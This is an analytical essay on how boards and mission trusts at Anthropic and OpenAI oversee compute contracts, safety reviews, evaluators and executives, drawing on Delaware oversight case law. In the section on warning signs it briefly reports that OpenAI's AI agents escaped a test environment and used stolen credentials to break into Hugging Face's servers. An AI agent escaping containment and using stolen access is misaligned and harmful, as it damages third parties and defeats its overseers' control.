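Anthropic's compute commitments have kept growing. In late October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put them at roughly $800 billion. Days later, the company's first amended filing gave $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The amendment of 10 November raised the figure to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about half of the total by the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch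 to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, which is slightly less than its commitments for the next year. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand even before the stock market listing, so the company is not short of money. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of its compute bill whether or not it uses the capacity.

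Not all of the $900.9 billion is equally binding. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the earlier $895.4 billion total was subject to conditions or termination rights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside that total.

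A contract's exit terms matter more to a board than its total value. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a tally of signed contracts, classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's as non-cancelable. These include minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic can end any of the three if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, and can drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft does not deliver. It cannot end the deals just because its directors now prefer a different strategy.

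The SpaceX contract is much looser. Either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook (2026). At $1.25 billion a month, the notice period would cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion, compared with as much as $45 billion over the full term to May 2029. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost another $3 billion to $5 billion. The short notice period is also a risk to Anthropic, because SpaceX is a competitor and can end the contract too.

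OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret because they mix plans with contracts. In February 2026, the company gave investors a compute spending target of about $600 billion, down from Altman's earlier figure of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By July, it had raised its projection to $750 billion by 2030, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A presentation from the same month put the compute bill at $856 billion but showed projected cash burn improving to $278 billion (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

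AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in contracts that OpenAI has signed, including some sums that are upper limits. Oracle and Microsoft account for about three-quarters of the total. Most of these contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI could cancel. Unsigned plans are easier to drop. In the same week it paused Stargate UK, OpenAI left talks over a data centre in Norway, and Microsoft leased the site instead, according to Network World (2026).

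Such contracts fix a company's scale but leave its choice of products fairly open, since it can move chips from a video generator to a coding tool. Anthropic's S-1 states that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. A board that later wanted to grow more slowly, stay out of a lucrative market or delay a model for safety reasons would still have to make the minimum payments. It might resell spare capacity, but probably at a low price if demand had fallen across the industry.

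Companies still have a good reason to sign capacity contracts early. At a conference in December 2025, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring. If it buys too little, customers may go to competitors. He said Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. That rule is cautious if the forecast is right, so directors need to test the forecast before the company signs, while they can still reduce the order.

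The argument from speed and expertise therefore supports delegating product decisions but not long compute contracts. A board could require its approval for every non-cancelable contract above a certain size and cap the total the company may owe. Without the cap, executives could sign a series of contracts that each look manageable but together commit the company to a rate of growth that no director approved.

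### OpenAI's directors look again at the data-centre deals

In April 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's directors had begun to examine its data-centre agreements more closely. They also questioned Altman's push for more compute while growth was slowing, according to Quartz (2026). Finance chief Sarah Friar had told colleagues that the company might be unable to pay for future contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough. Bisnow reported that the board was pressing for a more cautious and disciplined approach. OpenAI denied any significant internal disagreement, according to Coinlive.

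These accounts all repeat one newspaper's reporting, so they do not confirm each other. If the reporting is right, the directors were doing what oversight requires, but some of their questions were about existing deals. OpenAI does not have to reveal whether the board voted on those deals before executives signed them.

OpenAI's projected spending rose by at least a quarter between February and July, which suggests that the directors' doubts did little to restrain it. But its projected cash burn improved and its revenue picked up over the summer, so the directors may have had good reason to accept a larger plan. The board also gained financial experience in July, when the chief executives of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined the boards of both the company and its nonprofit parent (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

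### A named owner and a tested power to stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., October 2026) proposes that AI companies state publicly who can stop a consequential decision and who answers for letting it go ahead, which would make it easier to see who decided what. An answer is acceptable only if it contains a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a power to stop decisions, which somebody must have used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested this power may say so.

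The company would also have to record each decision before acting on it. The record would cover who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether the company could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. The public would see a summary, and an independent supervisor would read the rest. The proposal is mainly about training and releasing models, but the record is also meant to cover earlier decisions that make a release inevitable, which could include signing a large compute contract.

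For Anthropic's Amazon agreement, the named person might be the executive who proposed it, the date would be the day of signature, and the number could be the minimum annual payment, listed with the revenue needed to cover it. The entry on stopping would be the most revealing, because after signature it may be that nobody at Anthropic can stop the payments unless Amazon breaks the contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an irreversible decision is under control only if somebody can prevent or limit it beforehand. The entry would therefore have to be the board's power to refuse the agreement, and directors could show that this power works by pointing to a contract they had rejected or reduced.

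Making one named person responsible for a strategy change fits poorly with Delaware law, under which directors decide as a group. It makes sense for an executive to be responsible for the proposal while the board keeps the power to reject it.

The authors say that publishing such records would expose a company to scrutiny and cost money, but they don't estimate how much. Smaller developers would feel the fixed costs most. The authors also warn that people who fear personal blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A public list of who holds which power also shows outsiders whom to pressure, and a written warning that an executive overruled could be useful evidence for anyone suing the company.

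The evidence that the scheme would work is weak. Rosenbacke and colleagues support it with fifty older practices, such as the cord that lets any worker halt a Toyota production line, and with governance theories that they admit do not prove their case. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

The main objection is that a record by itself changes nothing. A company could log every warning and overrule each one, or write down the objections after the decision was made. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede the point, writing that if the record can change nothing, "the name is decoration". They propose an outside supervisor with the power to stop certain actions. This would need a contract and eventually a law.

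Part of the remedy already exists for changes to a company's own strategy, because a Delaware board can refuse a contract or dismiss the executive who proposed it. A record would help directors use those powers only if they received it before the contract was signed and the company's rules required them to vote on it.

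## What directors must know, and how they find out

Executives make most strategy changes without a board vote, so directors can object only if they hear about a change in time. Delaware's duty of oversight requires directors to set up ways for important information to reach them and to respond to warning signs. Judges developed this duty in lawsuits over kickbacks, money laundering, contaminated ice cream, air crashes and sexual harassment, and how far it applies to an AI company depends on those cases.

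### From Caremark to Boeing

In 1963, Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion did not need "a corporate system of espionage to ferret out wrongdoing". Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, expected more of directors. In August 1994, a federal grand jury indicted Caremark, a health-care company, over alleged kickbacks to a doctor, and shareholders quickly sued the directors on the company's behalf. Caremark later paid about $250 million in fines and settlements.

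Allen, who headed the Court of Chancery, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate reporting system. It should give them timely, accurate information about legal compliance and business performance. Directors can decide how detailed it should be.

Caremark's directors had very probably met this duty. The company had an internal audit plan, an ethics manual and a confidential hotline, and lawyers had advised the board that its contracts were legal. Allen set a high bar for liability, a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, partly because a lower one might discourage capable people from becoming directors.

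Ten years later, the Supreme Court adopted this standard. Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, set out two ways in which a board can fail:

- The directors make no attempt to set up a reporting system.
- The directors have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, so they do not learn of problems that need their attention. Ignoring a warning that does reach them also falls under this heading.

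In either case, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. Knowingly failing to do it is bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty. The D&O Diary (2026) points out that a company's charter therefore cannot shield directors from paying damages for such a breach.

The directors in *Stone* won because they had made an honest attempt to build a reporting system, even though it failed in practice. Their bank, AmSouth, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions, some linked to a Ponzi scheme. But the board had heard from a compliance officer every year, and one of its committees had reviewed the anti-money-laundering programme every quarter.

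Three people died in a 2015 listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, and the company recalled all its products. According to the complaint in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine 2019), managers had received ten positive tests for listeria during 2014. The board's minutes for that year mention sanitation once, when an executive said that an outside audit had gone well. No committee dealt with food safety, the board had no schedule for discussing it, and no rule required managers to report bad results to the board.

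Blue Bell's directors argued that the company followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that neither was a board-level system for monitoring food safety. It called food safety "mission critical" for a company with essentially one product and let the lawsuit continue. Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* explains that the ruling also matters for private companies, which would include OpenAI.

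Boeing's case comes closer to the situation of an AI company racing a rival. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. Zurn (2021) ruled in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* that shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure. No board committee was specifically responsible for overseeing aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but it focused on financial risk and never discussed the MAX's safety before regulators grounded the plane.

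*Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas, 2021) describes how the company's board gave the chief executive full authority to complete and build the aircraft without further approval. The directors were mainly concerned with how quickly and cheaply Boeing could compete with Airbus. Engineers reported their worries through an internal system that was not linked to the board. After the first crash, managers waited a week to notify the directors, then told them that attending the briefing was voluntary. The case ended in a $237.5 million settlement, according to JD Supra.

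The Blue Bell and Boeing rulings only allowed the lawsuits to proceed. The judges assumed that the shareholders' detailed allegations were true, and neither ruling found a director liable. Oversight claims almost never reach trial. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers did in July 2025, perhaps the first against a public company director to get that far, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled the next day. *Duty of Oversight* (2026), which discusses a new lawsuit over the 2024 failure of a Boeing door plug, says Delaware's courts still set a high bar for oversight claims.

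Even so, the cases give boards a strong reason to keep records. Before suing Boeing's directors, the shareholders used their right to inspect company records and received more than 44,100 documents. Zurn inferred that if the minutes did not mention a safety discussion, none had taken place. If an AI company's directors discuss a dangerous model capability only in private messages with the chief executive, they could have trouble proving that they did their job.

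### What executives must pass on

A board's reporting system depends on the executives who supply the information. In January 2023, *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) held that a company's officers, like its directors, have a duty of oversight. Shareholders had sued McDonald's head of human resources for allegedly harassing employees and ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment.

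An officer's duty normally covers only that officer's area of responsibility. Within it, officers must try to gather the relevant information and deal with warning signs or report them upward. But an officer who receives credible evidence that the company is breaking the law cannot dismiss it as "not in my area". As with directors, liability requires bad faith. The court allowed the claim against the McDonald's officer to proceed but dismissed the claims against the company's directors five weeks later, according to Goodwin (2023).

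At an AI company, this duty would apply to a chief technology officer who learns that a model did not get a required safety review. Unless directors have grounds to suspect deception, they may assume that such officers are honest. That assumption protects them less once they start to doubt the chief executive's word.

### Which strategy changes the duty covers

Allen wrote that a reporting system should cover business performance as well as legal compliance, but courts have been much less willing to enforce the requirement for business performance. After Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, its shareholders accused the directors of failing to monitor the risk. The Court of Chancery dismissed that claim in 2009. According to Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit*, the court found that directors who fail to monitor ordinary business risks are not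 personally liable unless they acted in bad faith.

The court treated the claim as an attempt to punish directors for decisions that "in hindsight, turned out poorly for the Company", as quoted in the Corporate Counsel Business Journal. Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009) says the court accepted for the first time that directors have a duty to oversee business performance, but made it extraordinarily difficult for a shareholder to win a case based on that duty.

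The distinction rests on the same worry about judging decisions in hindsight that supports the business judgment rule. That worry carries less weight when a company breaks the law, because directors have no discretion to choose illegal conduct.

Most of OpenAI's strategy changes in 2026 therefore fall outside the enforceable part of the duty. Closing Sora and turning towards business customers were lawful commercial choices, as were Anthropic's long compute contracts. If demand for AI collapsed and the payments ruined Anthropic, shareholders would probably lose an oversight claim unless they could show bad faith. The duty is weakest for the decisions that involve the most money, which strengthens the case for requiring a board vote on such contracts.

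The duty more easily covers changes that could injure people or break the law, such as releasing a model that had failed a safety test or giving AI agents access to other companies' computer systems. A single decision can also be only partly covered. If OpenAI had launched its adult chatbot, its directors' duty could have covered legal requirements to keep children out, but probably not whether the product would sell.

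Delaware courts have set no clear test for what counts as mission critical, according to the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*. It suggests, based on the cases, that a legal risk to the core business of a single-business company is a strong candidate. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble Blue Bell in this respect more than Alphabet or Meta do. But Boeing also had several lines of business, so a diversified company could not assume that AI safety is too small a part of its operations to be mission critical. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and these Delaware rulings do not bind Texas courts.

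Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues from the oversight cases that boards already face legal exposure if their companies use AI systems to improve AI systems. It compares this exposure with the requirements of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety. The argument is a reasonable extension of *Marchand*, but it is not a court ruling.

A warning sign makes the duty more concrete. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's directors could not plausibly call a similar break-in unforeseeable after that. If they asked for a plan and followed its progress, but it still failed, they would be in much the same position as AmSouth's directors. If they knew of the danger and chose to do nothing, they would risk the second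 kind of failure described in *Stone*.

### OpenAI's board loses trust in its chief executive

The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 shows what can happen when directors stop trusting their main source of information. In its statement dismissing Sam Altman, the board said that his lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", but it gave no examples.

Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, which invests in young AI companies, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

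OpenAI and its new directors disputed the significance of these complaints. Bret Taylor, who had become chairman, and fellow director Larry Summers replied in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. They also wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. OpenAI had said earlier that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he had no financial interest in it.

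The reply about ChatGPT is fairly strong. At launch, ChatGPT used few resources and contradicted no public promise, so it would have met none of the tests for a strategy change. A rule requiring notice of major launches might also have missed it, because OpenAI did not expect it to become a major product. The reply about the fund is weaker. Directors need to know about a chief executive's outside roles, even those that earn the executive nothing, so they can judge conflicts of interest themselves.

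The complaint about safety processes is the most serious of the three. A board that receives false information about safety reviews cannot monitor the risk those reviews are meant to control, even when a formal reporting system exists. Toner did not publish documents that would let outsiders check this complaint.

The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive lasted only four days. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Microsoft, then OpenAI's most important investor, also intervened. Because the board had published no evidence, employees and investors had little reason to accept its judgement over that of a successful chief executive.

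OpenAI's reconstituted board had the law firm WilmerHale review the events around Altman's dismissal. Stokel-Walker reports that the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. OpenAI said in its March 2024 summary of the findings that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also said that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. Altman said afterwards that he should have handled a dispute with one of the directors with "more grace and care".

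The review distinguishes trust from safety, but the two overlap if directors think a chief executive has misinformed them about safety reviews. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot see how the lawyers dealt with that overlap. The criticism of the board's haste is easier to accept. Directors who suspect they are being misled can hire their own investigators and question other executives before they act, and the answers might have helped OpenAI's board persuade the staff.

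### The evidence at the Musk trial

More evidence came out in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman went to trial. According to Gioino, former directors testified that Altman had misled them. Musk, an early backer of OpenAI who now owns a competing AI business, claimed that the company had illegally betrayed its nonprofit founding by becoming a for-profit.

*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts the sworn video deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". She also said that by the autumn of 2023 he was "not always" candid with her, and that he had undermined her and set executives against one another.

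If Murati's account is correct, the problem went beyond what Altman told the board. Directors who distrust a chief executive would naturally turn to other senior officers, but those officers can unknowingly pass on false information. A director could have avoided this by asking the lawyers directly whether they had cleared the model, or by requiring the safety board to report every exemption.

Murati's sworn testimony carries more weight than an anonymous leak because a witness who lies risks prosecution for perjury. But it is still one person's recollection of a conversation, and Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. Her testimony also concerns only one model review, so it does not establish how often OpenAI skipped such reviews.

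On 18 May 2026, the jury ruled against Musk on his claim about OpenAI's change from its nonprofit origins. Altman's candour with directors and executives came up as evidence, but it was not the claim before the jury. The verdict therefore did not decide whether Altman had misled the board or whether the directors were right to dismiss him.

### Sources that bypass the chief executive

Directors who hear only from the chief executive cannot easily check what they hear. Companies have four main alternatives.

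| Channel | Who gathers the information | Who should receive it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Executives and staff, or advisers the committee hires | The committee, then the full board | It may see only what managers choose to submit |
| Internal audit | Employees who check the company's own controls | The audit committee | It may lack the skill to test AI models, or leave safety out of its plan |
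| Whistleblowing | Any employee who notices a problem | A director or committee that the accused manager does not control | Fear of retaliation; some reports will be mistaken |
| Outside evaluator | Specialists from another organisation | The board, and the public where the contract allows it | The company controls access and confidential material |

A board committee can oversee a risk effectively only if it has been assigned that risk. Boeing's chief compliance officer reported to the audit committee as well as to the chief executive, but the annual updates did not address aircraft safety. Weinstein and colleagues recommend writing responsibility for a critical risk into a committee's charter and scheduling a presentation on it at least once a year. Once a year is too infrequent for a frontier AI company, where the committee would need a report before each major release and after each serious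 incident.

OpenAI also has an internal Safety Advisory Group, which assesses models and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, although the Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors of the nonprofit parent, can intervene. To use that power well, the committee needs the group's original recommendation, including any dissent, because an executive's summary could leave the dissent out.

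Internal audit is better suited to checking whether people followed a process than to judging the process itself. Auditors could compare the list of released models with the list of completed safety reviews and report to the directors any model released without one. This check would reveal a bypass of the kind Murati described, and auditors would not need to understand how the model works to do it.

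Whistleblowers can report things that nobody thought to check. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors after the WilmerHale review. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal process for reporting catastrophic risks and violations of the law. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. An allegation against the chief executive can therefore reach the rest of the board without the chief executive seeing it. However, if the company shares reports only quarterly, a warning about a model due for release next week could reach directors too late.

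### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely its staff can use these channels. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later.

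OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of what the three had done.

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on OpenAI's promises to keep its AI open to monitoring, and he removed anything sensitive from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety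 ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. Somebody can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator information it needs, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people who cause it trouble. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets such as model weights and security weaknesses. To judge the dismissals, a director would need to know what each researcher shared, whether METR needed it, which rule the disclosure broke, and how the company had treated similar breaches.

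The researchers also warned that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They offered no measurement of this effect, and they are not neutral observers, having just lost their jobs. But the risk is plausible whatever the three did, because OpenAI's public explanation was too vague for other employees to know what they can safely tell an evaluator.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the dismissed researchers addressed their open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They also posted it on X, so the directors almost certainly saw it. But an open letter is a drastic way to reach a board, and this one arrived after the dismissals. A company could instead require a committee of directors to review any proposed dismissal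 of a safety researcher who has been dealing with an outside evaluator. The committee would see the evidence while it could still change the outcome, and it would not need to decide ordinary personnel matters.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can be franker than employees because their careers do not depend on the company. But an evaluator that sees only a finished model cannot tell whether executives ignored an earlier warning. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced closer access for outside evaluators.

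Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff members had received access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The announcement came about a month after the three researchers had publicly urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

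METR has access similar to a bank examiner's, but not similar authority. A bank examiner reports to a government regulator that can order the bank to change its practices. METR's reports go to the public, after any redactions, and METR cannot order Anthropic or OpenAI to do anything. Each company's directors can give such orders, so they have the most use for the full findings. They would need to receive the unredacted report directly from the evaluator, before executives negotiate over what the public may read.

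## Trusts and foundations that choose the directors

An evaluator's report helps only if the directors who read it are willing to act, which depends partly on who can dismiss them. Directors who answer to investors have a reason to avoid costly delays. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a mission guardian chooses all or most of the directors instead. A mission guardian is a person or body without an ordinary investor's stake that can choose directors to protect the company's purpose. OpenAI's is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees.

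A guardian can have up to three powers:

- Choosing directors influences every later decision but settles none of them.
- A veto is a binding no before a decision takes effect.
- A right to be told in advance stops nothing, but it leaves time to use the other powers.

Suppose executives plan to sign a ten-year compute contract next week. A trust or foundation with a veto could block it, but one that can only choose directors would have to hear about the contract in time to persuade or replace them before the executives sign, since replacing them afterward would not cancel the payments.

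### How the OpenAI Foundation kept its power over the board

Until October 2025, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business through a limited liability company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the nonprofit as a charity, so OpenAI had to satisfy both before turning the business into a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring, counts 20 concessions they obtained.

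OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control, according to Not For Private Gain. Under the final terms, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls safety and security decisions and appoints the company's directors. But it lost its previous control over management, and the mission no longer outranks profit in ordinary business decisions, which include most strategy changes.

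Sources differ on whether only the Foundation can remove directors. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* describes this power as exclusive, while Not For Private Gain writes that only the Foundation can appoint directors but others can also remove them. If Not For Private Gain is right, other shareholders might be able to remove a director who had blocked a profitable product. The Foundation could then appoint somebody with the same views, so the difference matters only if the Foundation is slow or unwilling to do so.

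The Foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate before blocking a release. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) notes that the Foundation's $130 billion stake made it one of the world's richest charities. If blocking a release had cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would have lost $13 billion. Its directors could not have kept that money for themselves, but they might sincerely believe that a larger endowment does more good than delaying a model.

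### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI's promises to California are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, listed her conditions in a separate statement of no objection. Besides the rule that the company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions, which Not For Private Gain considers the most important concession, the conditions include the following:

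- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, must be people who do not sit on the company's board (Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)).
- The company must give the Foundation continued access to its research, tools and employees.
- Members of the Foundation's board must report to the attorneys general twice a year on progress towards the mission, and senior people from the company must do so every quarter.
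- The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before accepting any restriction on its governance rights.

The last two conditions come from *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, which adds that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court. That right and the 21 days' notice give them a good chance of stopping an attempt to weaken the Foundation before it takes effect.

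The notice rules cover changes in governance, not strategy, so OpenAI could close Sora or cut its compute plans without warning either office. Officials could still ask about such decisions at the quarterly meetings.

The rule on safety decisions is also unclear about what counts as a safety decision. The payments on a large compute contract, for example, may later pressure the company to release a model early. If directors treat the contract as purely financial, they may weigh shareholders' profits when they approve it.

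### The committee that can halt a release

Under the California agreement, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, Stokel-Walker reports. However, the chief executive can release a model without the committee's approval unless the committee objects, so the committee needs to hear about a release early. It has no say over purchases or product closures that raise no safety question.

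Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so if they wanted to replace that board for neglecting the mission, they would have to remove themselves from it. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law specialist, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals but told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

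The overlap has an advantage, because directors who serve on both boards learn about the company's plans firsthand. A fully separate Foundation would depend on what the company chose to tell it.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Together they appear to meet Delaware's two-director condition about a month before the deadline. Christiano can question executives and report what he learns to the Foundation, but he and Kolter cannot outvote the rest of the Foundation's board.

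Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The directors did dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but OpenAI's later review attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, and the directors had to reverse it within days. The committee's veto may be easier to use, because staff who would threaten to resign over the loss of a chief executive might accept a delay of a few weeks to one model.

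### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic divides votes among five classes of shares, according to the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed the day before it priced its shares.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders and other investors | One vote per share on general matters; 49.9% of the total at most | Yes |
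| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The founder share carries 50.1% of the vote on general proposals and on three board seats. The Trust's four seats are filled in a separate vote. The founder share's voting power adjusts automatically to stay at 50.1%. If the Class A shares carry *A* votes and the founder share carries *F*, then *F*/(*A* + *F*) = 0.501, which makes *F* about 1.004 times *A*. The founders therefore keep their majority in those votes even if more Class A shares are sold.

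Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion Class A shares in the offering. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders own about 240 million each, or 1.68 billion together. If only the founders and the buyers held Class A shares, the buyers would have about 40% of the Class A votes, or 20% of all votes on general matters. Their actual share is lower because other investors also hold Class A shares.

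Public shareholders cannot elect any director by themselves, even if all Class A holders vote together. If they all backed one candidate for any of the three seats they vote on, and the founders' company used its special share to back another, the founders' candidate would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Class A holders have no vote on the Trust's four seats.

Some companies use cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes for several seats behind one candidate. With three seats to fill, any group with more than a quarter of the votes can be sure of electing one director. Anthropic's public shareholders have no such way to secure a seat. Lichtenberg quotes the company's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes or board elections.

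Public shareholders' votes could matter if the founders disagreed. When no majority of them agrees on how to vote the founder share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a Class A majority would win.

The founder share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain at Anthropic for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their equity, but Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the founder share.

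The Trust would still choose the majority of the board, and Class A holders would then control the vote for the other three seats. But the board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, so replacing all three directors outside the Trust's control could take several annual elections.

### What the trustees can do about strategy

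When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it wrote that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions "or in our ordinary commercial strategy". It expected them to focus on extreme events, for example by making sure that executives check future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's later S-1 goes further, giving the trustees no authority to manage the business or set its strategy.

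The trustees therefore have no direct say in closing a product or pursuing new customers. Anthropic's long compute contracts are a harder case, because buying capacity is ordinary business for an AI developer but also makes it more expensive to hold back a dangerous model. The trustees cannot veto such a contract, but they can dismiss directors who approved it or choose directors who would refuse it.

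That power has little effect when seats stay empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous author, Jay Kreps, who held one of the Trust's four seats, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left their appointees with three of the six occupied seats. The charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei could have decided an evenly split vote against the Trust's directors.

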